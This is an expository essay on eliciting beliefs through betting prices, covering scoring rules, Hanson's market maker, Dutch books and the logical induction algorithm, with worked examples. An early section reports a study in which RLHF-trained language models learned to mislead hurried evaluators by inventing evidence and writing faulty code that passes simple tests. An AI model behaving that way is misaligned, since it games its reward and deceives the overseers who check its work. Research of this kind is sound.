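# Logical induction and markets of bounded traders as ways of eliciting beliefs

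## Betting prices as a way to learn what a better-informed reasoner believes

Elicitation means getting a reasoner to report what it believes by rewarding or testing its reports. This is easy when the recipient can check a report, but much harder when the reasoner knows more than the recipient or can compute more. For example, a patient might ask a specialist about a scan, or a programmer might ask an AI system whether ten thousand lines of code contain a security hole. The checker, the person or program that tests the reports, can verify a few of them and has to decide how far to believe the rest.

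One old way to learn what a better-informed reasoner believes is to have it bet. The odds at which someone will bet on a claim indicate how confident they are, even to an onlooker who could not follow their reasons. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to mathematics. It treats a reasoner's probabilities for logical sentences as market prices and requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy make unlimited profit from those prices at limited risk. Each trader in this scheme has little computing power. If such traders could make a much stronger reasoner's prices reflect its beliefs, a checker would have a way to trust answers that nobody on the checker's side could have worked out.

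### Looking right and being right

Suppose the checker pays for each report that looks correct on inspection. The reasoner then earns the most by producing whatever the checker will approve, and approval is evidence of truth only to the extent that the checker can tell true reports from convincing false ones.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how far human approval of a model's outputs differed from their correctness. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a language model towards outputs that human raters, or an automatic stand-in for them, score highly. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Another wrote short programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test. The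 researchers knew the correct answers independently. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but barely changed correctness. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong outputs. On the questions, under one of the rewards, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had picked up habits such as inventing supporting evidence, or writing faulty programs that still passed the simple tests an evaluator would think to run.

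The models had only about seven billion parameters each and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the incentive requires only a checker with blind spots and a reward that depends on the checker's verdict.

True statements can mislead even a perfectly rational reader who checks them carefully. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a small example. A buyer of information thinks an event has probability 0.1. The seller knows two facts. Learning only the first would move the buyer to 0.4, but learning both would move her to 0.2, because the second fact weakens the first. If the seller's pay depends on how useful the information seems to the buyer after she reads it, he earns more by revealing only the first fact. The buyer then ends up at 0.4, although everything the seller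 knows supports 0.2.

The buyer would like to pay according to whether the event happens. This is possible for some questions, and for those the theory of how to pay for honest reports is well developed.

### Shares, prices and honest reports

In prediction markets and logical induction, a share is a bet on a sentence that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if health authorities confirm avian flu in the United States by a set date. Someone who thinks this has a 30% chance, and who cares only about expected money, expects to gain by buying below 30 cents or selling above it. Such trades pull the price towards what the traders believe, so people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 0.3.

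Such prices have done well in practice. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, cites internal markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and a market on American presidential elections that came closer than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. In both cases, though, the answer eventually became public.

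With a single reasoner there is no need for a market. The checker can ask for a probability, wait for the outcome, and pay by a formula. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting its actual probability. Plenty of reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, against $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and a flat $2 for "unsure". An evaluator who leaned only slightly one way, at 60%, would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. Claiming certainty always pays best under that scheme. (The researchers knew this. They wanted to discourage fence-sitting, and they warn against reading the answers as probabilities.)

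The logarithmic rule does pass. If the forecaster reports probabilities r₁, …, rₙ for n possible outcomes, and outcome i occurs, the payment is

sᵢ(r) = aᵢ + b·ln(rᵢ),

where b is a positive constant and the aᵢ are constants that the sponsor can choose so as to keep typical payments positive. Take two outcomes, and a forecaster who believes the event has probability p but reports r. Leaving the constants aside, the expected payment is

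b·[p·ln(r) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − r)].

The derivative of the expected payment with respect to r is b·[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)]. This is positive when r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above, so the expected payment is highest when the report equals the belief. With b = 1 and a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.61. Reporting 0.9 lowers it to −0.76, and reporting 0.5 lowers it to −0.69. For any number of outcomes, misreporting lowers the expected payment by b·Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), which is never negative and is zero only when the report matches the belief.

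The rule also fixes the problem in the case of the two facts, provided somebody eventually observes the event. Suppose the seller receives the logarithmic score of the buyer's final probability. Knowing both facts, he gives the event a probability of 0.2. His expected score is −0.50 if he brings her to 0.2 and −0.59 if he leaves her at 0.4, so he does better by mentioning the second fact.

Hanson says that for a proper scoring rule to elicit honest reports, the forecaster must be risk-neutral, valuing money in proportion to its amount, and must have no separate stake in which outcome occurs. Even then, the rule elicits only what the forecaster believes, so a forecaster who is sincerely mistaken will report the wrong number.

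### Hanson's market maker

A sponsor who uses a scoring rule to pay a hundred forecasters separately spends a hundred times as much as on one forecaster and gets a hundred different numbers. An ordinary betting exchange gives a single price, but each trade needs someone on the other side, and a rational trader may wonder whether a willing counterparty knows something they don't.

Hanson's market scoring rule combines the two mechanisms. The sponsor posts an initial set of probabilities. Anyone may replace the current probabilities by paying the previous forecaster's score and receiving the score for the new report. A trader who moves the probabilities from r to r′ makes a net profit of sᵢ(r′) − sᵢ(r) when outcome i occurs. The previous report is already fixed, so the trader can only influence sᵢ(r′) and faces the same problem as a lone forecaster under a proper rule. The scores for intermediate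 reports cancel across all the payments, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last report's score and the first's, however many people took part.

In practice people would sooner buy and sell shares than rewrite a list of probabilities, and an equivalent version of the logarithmic rule lets them. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, set it out as follows. Let qᵢ be the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold between them. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, keeps track of the cost function

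C(q) = b·ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)).

A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase is the slope of C,

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b),

and these prices always add up to 1.

In a market with b = 100 and two outcomes, an event happening or not happening, each price is 0.5 when nobody holds any shares. A trader who thinks the event's price should be 0.9 must buy 100·ln(9) ≈ 219.7 shares in it to move the price there, because her target prices, 0.9 and 0.1, are in the ratio 9 to 1. The shares cost 100·ln(9 + 1) − 100·ln(1 + 1) = 100·ln(5) ≈ $160.9, or about 73 cents each on average, because the price rises as she buys. If the event happens, her shares pay $219.7 and she earns about $58.8. If it doesn't, she loses the $160.9 she spent. The scoring rule gives the same gain and loss directly, as 100·ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 58.8 and 100·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −160.9.

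At her probability of 0.9, she expects the trade to earn 0.9 × 58.8 − 0.1 × 160.9 ≈ $36.8. A trader whose probability was 0.7 would expect to lose about $7 by pushing the price to 0.9 and to gain about $8 by stopping at 0.7.

The sponsor subsidises the market and knows the maximum loss in advance. Starting with no shares sold, the market maker can lose at most b·ln(n), here 100·ln(2) ≈ $69.3, a loss that occurs if traders push the price of the true outcome to 1. Raising b makes the price harder to move but also raises the maximum loss. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen, 2012) finds that, among market makers with the same maximum loss, none can absorb more trade than the others at every price, so a different formula does not remove the trade-off.

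The honesty guarantee holds for someone who trades only once. As Chen and Pennock point out, a clever trader who can come back may first push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting the price.

Keeping the prices of logically related bets consistent can also be computationally hard. For example, a horse that wins has finished in the top two, but racetracks handle the two bets separately, so their odds can become inconsistent. A single logarithmic market over all possible finishing orders would keep every such price consistent. Hanson showed that covering all combinations of a set of basic bets requires no larger subsidy than covering the basic bets alone. But Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved that computing the prices is #P-hard, even if traders may only bet on a given horse finishing in a given position. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as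 counting all the solutions of a puzzle whose individual solutions are quick to verify, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems.

### Dutch books and the digits of pi

Inconsistent betting prices can expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone with confidence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. This person regards $75 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Buying both bets costs $105, and exactly one of them will pay, so the person loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

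A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger in passing in "Truth and Probability", and in 1937 Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they are not open to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, betting odds that violate the axioms of probability always permit a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny separately proved a converse in 1955, that odds which obey the axioms do not permit one, given suitable limits on the bets. Defenders of the argument conclude that rational degrees of belief obey the axioms. Critics reply that people can simply decline to bet, and that the prospect of losing money is an odd reason for believing one thing over another. The argument has more force for a market, where declining is not an option because posting a price means offering to trade at it.

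In the version of the axioms relevant here, every logical truth has probability 1. A Dutch book against a reasoner who violates this axiom takes only one bet. If the reasoner prices a share in a logical truth at 80 cents, a bookie buys it and collects $1, so the reasoner is certain to lose 20 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Most people don't know whether it is true and would give it a probability of about 1 in 10. But the digit is not random. If the sentence is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so the sentence must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If the sentence is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives the sentence probability 0, so a coherent reasoner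 can never answer "about 0.1".

A coherent reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, does not help, because it handles new observations of the world, and a person who computes the digit has only thought for longer. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that mathematicians nonetheless routinely hold sensible degrees of belief about logical questions, such as the Riemann hypothesis or whether some very large number is prime.

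The statistician Leonard Savage complained that someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Hacking took up the complaint in the 1960s and observed that the difficulty is entirely general.

A bookie can exploit a price of 10 cents on the digit being a 7 only after finding out what the digit is. He then buys if it is a 7 and sells if it is not. The *Dutch Book Arguments* entry cites much the same observation from Kennedy and Chihara in 1979, that a reasoner's incoherent odds may go unpunished when making the book requires knowing some very complicated logical truth. So whether the reasoner faces a sure loss depends on who is betting against them. Garrabrant and colleagues built their weaker standard on this observation, requiring only that the reasoner's prices hold up against bookies with limited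 computing time.

With weaker bookies, a reasoner may reasonably price a bet that the digit is 7 at 0.1 before computing the digit. This leniency is a worry for anyone using prices to check what the reasoner believes, because a reasoner that has computed the digit and knows it is 7 could still post 0.1. A bookie who cannot compute the digit would see nothing unusual in that price and would have no sure way to profit from it. Over thousands of such prices, he might do better if the false ones follow a pattern he can find, but he might not. It is therefore unclear whether the failure of bounded traders (those with limited computing time) to exploit a stronger reasoner's prices is good evidence that the prices match its beliefs.

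## The logical induction criterion: prices that no bounded trader can exploit

A market satisfies Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Each of these terms has an exact definition, and some definitions differ from the ordinary meanings of the words. For example, a trader can count as exploiting a market without ever ending up with a profit.

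### Prices, proofs and worlds

The sentences come from a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence φ a rational number P(φ) between 0 and 1, the price in dollars of a share in φ. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, then on day n anyone may buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents, and the reasoner behind the market gives φ a probability of 75%. The definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a market may price both a sentence and its negation at 90 cents.

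A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains every sentence proven by day n. In the paper's standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

The paper uses worlds to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if the truth values of compound sentences follow from those of their parts by the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A sentence beginning "there is a number such that…" counts as a single part, with no inner structure. On day n, the paper considers only the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in Dₙ is true.

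This is a weak kind of consistency. Early on, it allows a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8, and it excludes such worlds only once the deductive process releases sentences that contradict them. The weakness is deliberate, because a program can check any finite part of a world against Dₙ, but no program can decide in general whether a world is consistent with all the consequences of arithmetic.

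### Traders and their orders

A trading strategy for day n is an affine combination of sentences, which means a weighted sum plus a constant:

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ.

Here ξᵢ is the number of shares of φᵢ to buy (negative for a sale), and c is the cash that changes hands, c = −Σ ξᵢ·Pₙ(φᵢ). Suppose a trader buys 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents. The purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the order is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Every order is worth zero at that day's prices, so a trader can gain only if the shares later turn out to be worth something different.

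The quantities ξᵢ are formulas whose inputs are the market's prices up to and including day n. They are built from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and 1/max(1, x), a form of division that never divides by zero. For example, max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) gives an order of 0.3 shares if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7.

A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, …, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, outputs Tₙ in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Later strategies may therefore take longer to compute. The market's prices, by contrast, may take any finite time to compute.

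The definition uses polynomial time for convenience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, says that this choice is not crucial. A stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would make the traders less capable, so the market would have fewer patterns to match and could run faster.

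### What counts as exploitation

Suppose a trader buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. (The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.) The trader pays a net $2.47. Before any proofs arrive, one propositionally consistent world makes "1 + 1 = 2" false and Goldbach's conjecture true. In that world the trader's purchases are worthless and it owes $4 on the shares it sold, so its net worth is −$6.47. Once the deductive process has released "1 + 1 = 2", the trader's net worth is $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

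The paper calls such valuations plausible assessments of the trader's net worth. A trader exploits a market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W a propositionally consistent world in which all of Dₙ is true }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The set collects every plausible assessment on every day. Exploitation thus means that the trader's plausible losses never pass some fixed amount, while its plausible gains eventually pass any amount one cares to name.

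For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 11. By day 10 the trader has spent $5, and its plausible net worth ranges from −$5 to $5. From day 11 on, the sentence is true in every remaining world, so each share has earned 50 cents. The trader's net worth is $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its net worth grows without limit and it never had more than $5 at risk.

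Other traders profit from inconsistent prices without any proof. A sentence φ and its double negation ¬¬φ ("it is not the case that φ is false") have the same truth value in every propositionally consistent world. One of the paper's strategies is to buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, trading a number of shares equal to the price gap in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 50, the trader buys 0.1 shares of φ for 4 cents and sells 0.1 shares of ¬¬φ for 5 cents. The payoffs cancel in every such world, so the trader keeps 1 cent. If the gap persists, the trader gains a cent a day at no risk and exploits the market.

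A third example shows why the definition uses worlds instead of actual payouts. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, as when φ is a sentence that the axioms leave undecided and ψ is its negation. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead.

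The deductive process will never establish which sentence is true, so neither bet ever settles. But at least one of the two must be true, so their prices should add up to at least $1. If the trader can keep buying them at 20 and 30 cents, it exploits the market. The criterion therefore constrains the prices of sentences that can never be proved or disproved, though only through their logical relations to other sentences.

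### Why orders must vary smoothly with prices

Every formula a trader may use is continuous in the prices, so a small enough change in price changes the order only slightly. Without this requirement, no market could satisfy the criterion.

Suppose a sentence χ is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At a price of 30 cents, χ is true and buyers gain 70 cents a share, while at 50 cents or more, χ is false and sellers keep the whole price. A trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise therefore gains at least 50 cents at any price. It could repeat this with new sentences about later days' prices, each time waiting until the deductive process had settled the previous bet. It would never have more than 50 cents at risk and would exploit every possible market.

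A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. It might buy one share at any price up to 49 cents and sell one share at any price from 51 cents, with its order changing evenly between those prices and reaching zero at exactly 50 cents. If the market posts that price, χ is false, but the trader makes nothing because it places no order. The same holds for any continuous trader that would buy at one price and sell at a higher one, since its order must pass through zero somewhere between the two. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Yuan's post, describes a bookie who would like to bet for a sentence above 60% and against it below, but has to move gradually from one bet to the other within a small interval around 60%.

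Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as meaning that traders see prices with only finite precision. This restricts traders very little. To trade only above some price threshold, a trader can use an order that is zero up to the threshold and rises to full size over an arbitrarily narrow interval just above it.

### Hard cases

A trader can make a large profit without exploiting the market. A trader that buys a million shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents on the first day and never trades again gains $500,000. The criterion permits this because the gain is finite. It sets no maximum for such profits and no date by which they must end.

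A market can still fail the criterion when one particular trader's profits are finite. Suppose the price gap between φ and ¬¬φ is 1/n dollars on day n. The trader described above then gains 1/n² dollars that day, and its gains over all time add up to less than $1.65. But a second trader that multiplies the same order by n² gains $1 every day, still at no risk, and so exploits the market.

A trader exploits the market only if its plausible gains are unlimited and its plausible losses are limited. Suppose a trader pays 50 cents every day for a share in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. After n days, its plausible net worth ranges from −n/2 to n/2 dollars. This range grows without limit in both directions, so the trader has not shown that the price is wrong.

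Prices may also be absurd on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. Their example is to set every price to zero on day 23. Traders can buy true sentences for nothing that day, but each buys only a finite number of shares, so each gains only a finite amount. The same is true if the prices are nonsense for the first billion days. No finite record of prices can therefore show whether a market meets the criterion. A checker who sees no trader do well against a stronger reasoner's prices for a year cannot conclude that the reasoner is a logical inductor. The checker also cannot rule this out if a trader does well all year, because that trader might gain nothing more afterward.

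Under this definition, a trader can exploit even prices that are exactly right. For example, a deductive process might work through an endless list of unrelated true sentences, confirming the first on day 2, the second on day 4, and so on. A reasoner who knows the whole list prices every sentence on it at $1 from the start. On day n, a trader sells one share of the nth sentence for $1. It pays the dollar back if the sentence is true and keeps it if the sentence is false, so it can never lose money. By day 100, the deductive process has confirmed only the first fifty sentences. Some propositionally consistent world makes the other fifty false, so the trader's plausible net worth runs up to $50. By day 1,000 it runs up to $500. Because this maximum keeps growing, the trader exploits the market, even though every bet will eventually break even.

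These prices fail the criterion because they express certainty before the proofs arrive. To avoid exploitation by this trader, the market would have to price the sentences slightly below $1, by enough that the trader's small losses added up without limit. This matters for eliciting beliefs from a stronger reasoner, because one that posted what it knew would fail the criterion, and to pass it would have to appear less certain than it was.

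### Dutch books, calibration and regret

The all-knowing reasoner's prices are coherent, so no bookie can make a Dutch book against them. A bookie can normally make one against a logical inductor's prices on any given day, though, because some theorems still cost less than $1. Neither immunity to Dutch books nor the logical induction criterion implies the other.

The criterion is weaker than the full condition against Dutch books because it limits the bookies' computing time and tolerates any finite loss to them. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an unfinished commentary on the 2016 paper, points out that the bookie has the easier task, since it has to find only one flaw while the reasoner has to keep all its beliefs consistent. The criterion is stricter in another respect, because a Dutch book must make money in every possible case, whereas a trader exploits the market if its losses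 are limited in all plausible worlds and its gains are unlimited in some of them.

Calibration is a different test, and a forecaster can pass it while ignoring obvious patterns. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the sentences it gives a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true. Suppose the nth sentence in a sequence is "the sum of n ones is even", and a market prices every sentence in the sequence at 50 cents. Half the sentences are true, so the market is perfectly calibrated. But a trader can count the ones, buy when n is even and sell when n is odd, and gain 50 cents on every sentence. If the deductive process settles each sentence within ten days, the trader never has more than about $5 at risk, so it exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a forecaster can also cheat by giving 80% to sentences it knows to be true, to improve the record of its other 80%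 forecasts.

Sensible prices can look badly calibrated. The paper describes a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in a block are all true or all false depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. A reasoner who cannot compute those digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. But if the fourth block is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If a later block is false, most of the sentences up to that point are false. Logical inductors satisfy a form of calibration in the long run, but the guarantee doesn't cover sequences like this one.

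The machine learning guarantee most similar to the logical induction criterion is the no-regret guarantee. In each round, a learner makes a prediction, sees the outcome and incurs a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in a fixed group, chosen in hindsight. The learner has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below. Total regret can grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

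Logical induction forbids a trader with limited possible losses from making unlimited gains, however slowly they grow. Suppose a trader never has more than $1 at risk, and its net worth on day n is √n dollars. By day 10,000 it has gained $100, an average of 1 cent a day, and the average keeps falling towards zero. The market would pass a test based on average gains, but it fails the criterion because the trader's total gains have no limit. An ordinary no-regret learner also can total its losses only after outcomes are known, while the criterion values bets in every plausible world, including bets that never settle.

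Many no-regret algorithms have the practical advantage of an explicit bound on regret after any given number of rounds, so a user can tell how badly the learner might have done by then. The logical induction criterion gives no such bound, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the good properties they derive from it hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear.

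### One algorithm for every deductive process

Because the criterion is relative to a deductive process, a market can sometimes satisfy it by having the answers built in. Suppose the language has only two basic sentences, A and B, and the deductive process releases both on the first day. A program that always prices A and B at $1, and each compound sentence at $1 if A and B make it true and $0 if they make it false, is a logical inductor over that process, because only one world is left from the start and every order is worth zero in it. But the program has not learned anything. If the deductive process releases "not A" and "not B" instead, a trader that sells one share of A each day at $1 gains $1 a day forever.

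The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. The proof gives a single procedure that takes any deductive process as input and computes the prices from it. This procedure cannot rely on advance knowledge of what the deductive process will release, so it has to improve its prices using the sentences already proven and the trades that bounded traders would make.

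## How the logical induction algorithm computes its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues build the algorithm from three smaller programs. The market maker takes one day's trading strategy and finds prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget. The trading firm combines all the efficiently computable traders, each on many different budgets, into one large trader. Each day, the algorithm works out the firm's strategy and passes it to the market maker, which sets that day's prices. No efficiently computable trader can exploit these prices, because the firm would then exploit them too, and the market maker prevents that.

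### The market maker

Hanson's market maker posts a price and then fills whatever orders arrive, so it can lose money to anyone better informed. The market maker in logical induction sets its prices after receiving the orders. It can do this because each trader submits a formula that gives its order at every possible price.

The task is simple when there is only one sentence to price. If the formula gives a buy order at low prices and a sell order at high ones, the market maker posts a price in between at which the order is zero. If the formula gives a buy order at every price, the market maker posts $1, since a share bought at $1 can't make a profit. If it gives a sell order at every price, the market maker posts $0.

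With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the market maker has to find all the prices together. The paper shows that suitable prices exist by using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a box of any finite dimension, this theorem says that every continuous function from the box to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Let V be a list of prices for the sentences that the strategy mentions, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the strategy buys at those prices. The paper defines a new list of prices by

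fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

This function raises the price of each sentence that the strategy buys and lowers the price of each sentence that it sells, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. It does this by adding a number of shares to a price, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is odd, but the proof depends only on the direction of the change. Orders are continuous in the prices, so fix is continuous too, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a list of prices that fix leaves unchanged.

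At those prices, any sentence that the strategy buys must already cost $1, or fix would have raised its price. Any sentence that it sells must cost $0. In a world W, the strategy's gain on φ is

(W(φ) − V(φ)) · T(V)[φ],

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. A purchase at $1 or a sale at $0 makes this zero or negative, so the strategy gains nothing in any world, even one in which φ and its negation are both true.

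Brouwer's theorem does not give a way to find these prices, and they may be irrational. For example, if a trader buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p, its order is zero only at p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071. The market maker therefore accepts any rational prices at which the strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in every world. On day 10 this limit is about a tenth of a cent, and a price of 0.707 is close enough because the trader would gain less than a hundredth of a cent.

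To find such prices, the program tries lists of rational prices one by one. A strategy involves only finitely many sentences, so the program can test each list against every combination of truth values for them. Rational prices close enough to the exact solution always pass, so the search ends.

By day n, the trader's total gain is at most

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2⁻ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ

dollars in any world. A trader that faces this market maker every day can therefore never get $1 ahead, and so it never exploits the market, whatever the deductive process releases.

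### The budgeter

The market maker handles only one trader, so the algorithm has to merge all the traders into one. The budgeter limits each trader's losses so that they don't hide another trader's gains. Without it, if one trader gained 10 cents a day and another lost $1 a day, the sum of their orders would lose 90 cents a day, and the market would look safe even though the first trader was exploiting it.

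Take a trader with a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. For each plausible world W, let w be the trader's net worth in W from earlier days, and let ℓ be the amount that today's order would lose in W. The budgeter multiplies today's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, ℓ/(b + w)).

The trader has b + w dollars left to lose in W. If today's order could not lose more than that in any plausible world, the factor is 1 and the order is unchanged. If the order could lose twice as much as the trader has left, the budgeter halves it. Once a trader's net worth falls to −b or below in some plausible world, the budgeter cancels all its orders from the next day on. For both rules, the budgeter calculates net worth from the trader's original orders, before any scaling.

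Under these rules, the budgeted trader's plausible losses never exceed b. A trader whose net worth would have stayed above −b without them trades as before. Any trader that exploits the market has some limit on its plausible losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged. The scaled order is still a continuous formula that traders may submit, so the market maker can use it to set prices.

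### The trading firm

The algorithm first lists the efficiently computable traders so that it can combine them. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, trader k runs the program in the kth pair for at most the number of steps that the pair's polynomial allows for n. If the program produces a valid strategy in time, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader places no order. The list therefore contains every efficiently computable trader and no others.

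Trader k joins the firm on day k, so the firm has only n traders on day n. The firm's combined order is

Fₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · Bₙ(b, k),

where k runs from 1 to n, b runs over all positive whole numbers, and Bₙ(b, k) is trader k's order after scaling to a budget of b dollars. The first trader with a $1 budget has weight 1/4, the first trader with a $2 budget has weight 1/8, and the tenth trader with a $5 budget has weight 1/32,768. The infinite range of budgets causes no difficulty. Beyond some size, budgets no longer affect a trader's order, so the program can add the remaining weights together.

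The version of trader k with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the firm as a whole can never lose more than

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = 2

dollars, however many traders join it.

Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. It is trader k on the list for some k. Joining on day k makes it miss only finitely many trades, which change its net worth by a finite amount, so it still exploits the prices. It also does so on some budget b that never restrains it. The firm holds 2^(−k−b) of this version, and the rest of the firm loses at most $2. If the version's net worth is X in some plausible world, the firm's net worth there is at least

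2^(−k−b) · X − 2.

X has no upper limit, so neither does the firm's net worth. But the market maker sets prices against the firm every day, which keeps the firm's net worth below $1. This contradiction proves that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, so the algorithm meets the logical induction criterion.

The same inequality limits how much each trader can gain. Since 2^(−k−b) · X − 2 must be less than 1, X must be less than 3 · 2^(k+b). For the tenth trader with a $5 budget, the limit is $98,304. The criterion sets no maximum for finite profits, so this limit is an extra guarantee from the algorithm, but it is too high to be useful for most traders. The millionth trader does not start trading until day 1,000,000, and even with a $1 budget, its limit in dollars has more than 300,000 digits.

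### Two traders and one sentence

Suppose a market has one sentence, φ, and two traders. Trader A buys 12.5·(0.9 − p) shares at price p, which is one share for every 8 cents that the price is below 90 cents. Above 90 cents the order is negative, which means A sells. Trader B's order is 12.5·(0.5 − p), so B buys below 50 cents and sells above it. A has a budget of $10 and B has $1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both orders count at full weight, and suppose that the deductive process releases nothing about φ for the first three days.

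On day 1, the combined order is 12.5·(1.4 − 2p), which is zero at a price of 70 cents. At that price, A buys 2.5 shares and B sells 2.5. If φ is true, B loses 30 cents on each share, or 75 cents in all, which is within its budget.

The market maker could not have found this price by applying the function fix repeatedly. At a starting price of 65 cents, the combined order is to buy 1.25 shares, so fix moves the price to $1. At $1, the combined order is to sell 7.5 shares, so fix moves the price to $0. The next application moves it back to $1, and the price alternates between $0 and $1 forever.

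On day 2, B has only 25 cents left to lose in the world where φ is true. If the price were still 70 cents, the budgeter would cut B's sale to a third of its size, and A would be buying more than B was selling. The price therefore has to rise. With 25 cents left, B can sell at most 0.25/(1 − p) shares, so the two orders cancel when

12.5·(0.9 − p) = 0.25/(1 − p).

The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 0.8. By day 3 the budgeter has cancelled all of B's orders, and the price rises to 90 cents, where A doesn't trade either.

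| Day | Price of φ | Shares A buys | Shares B would sell without a budget | Shares B sells | What B has left to lose if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | $0.25 |
| 2 | $0.80 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.25 | $0 |
| 3 | $0.90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $0 |

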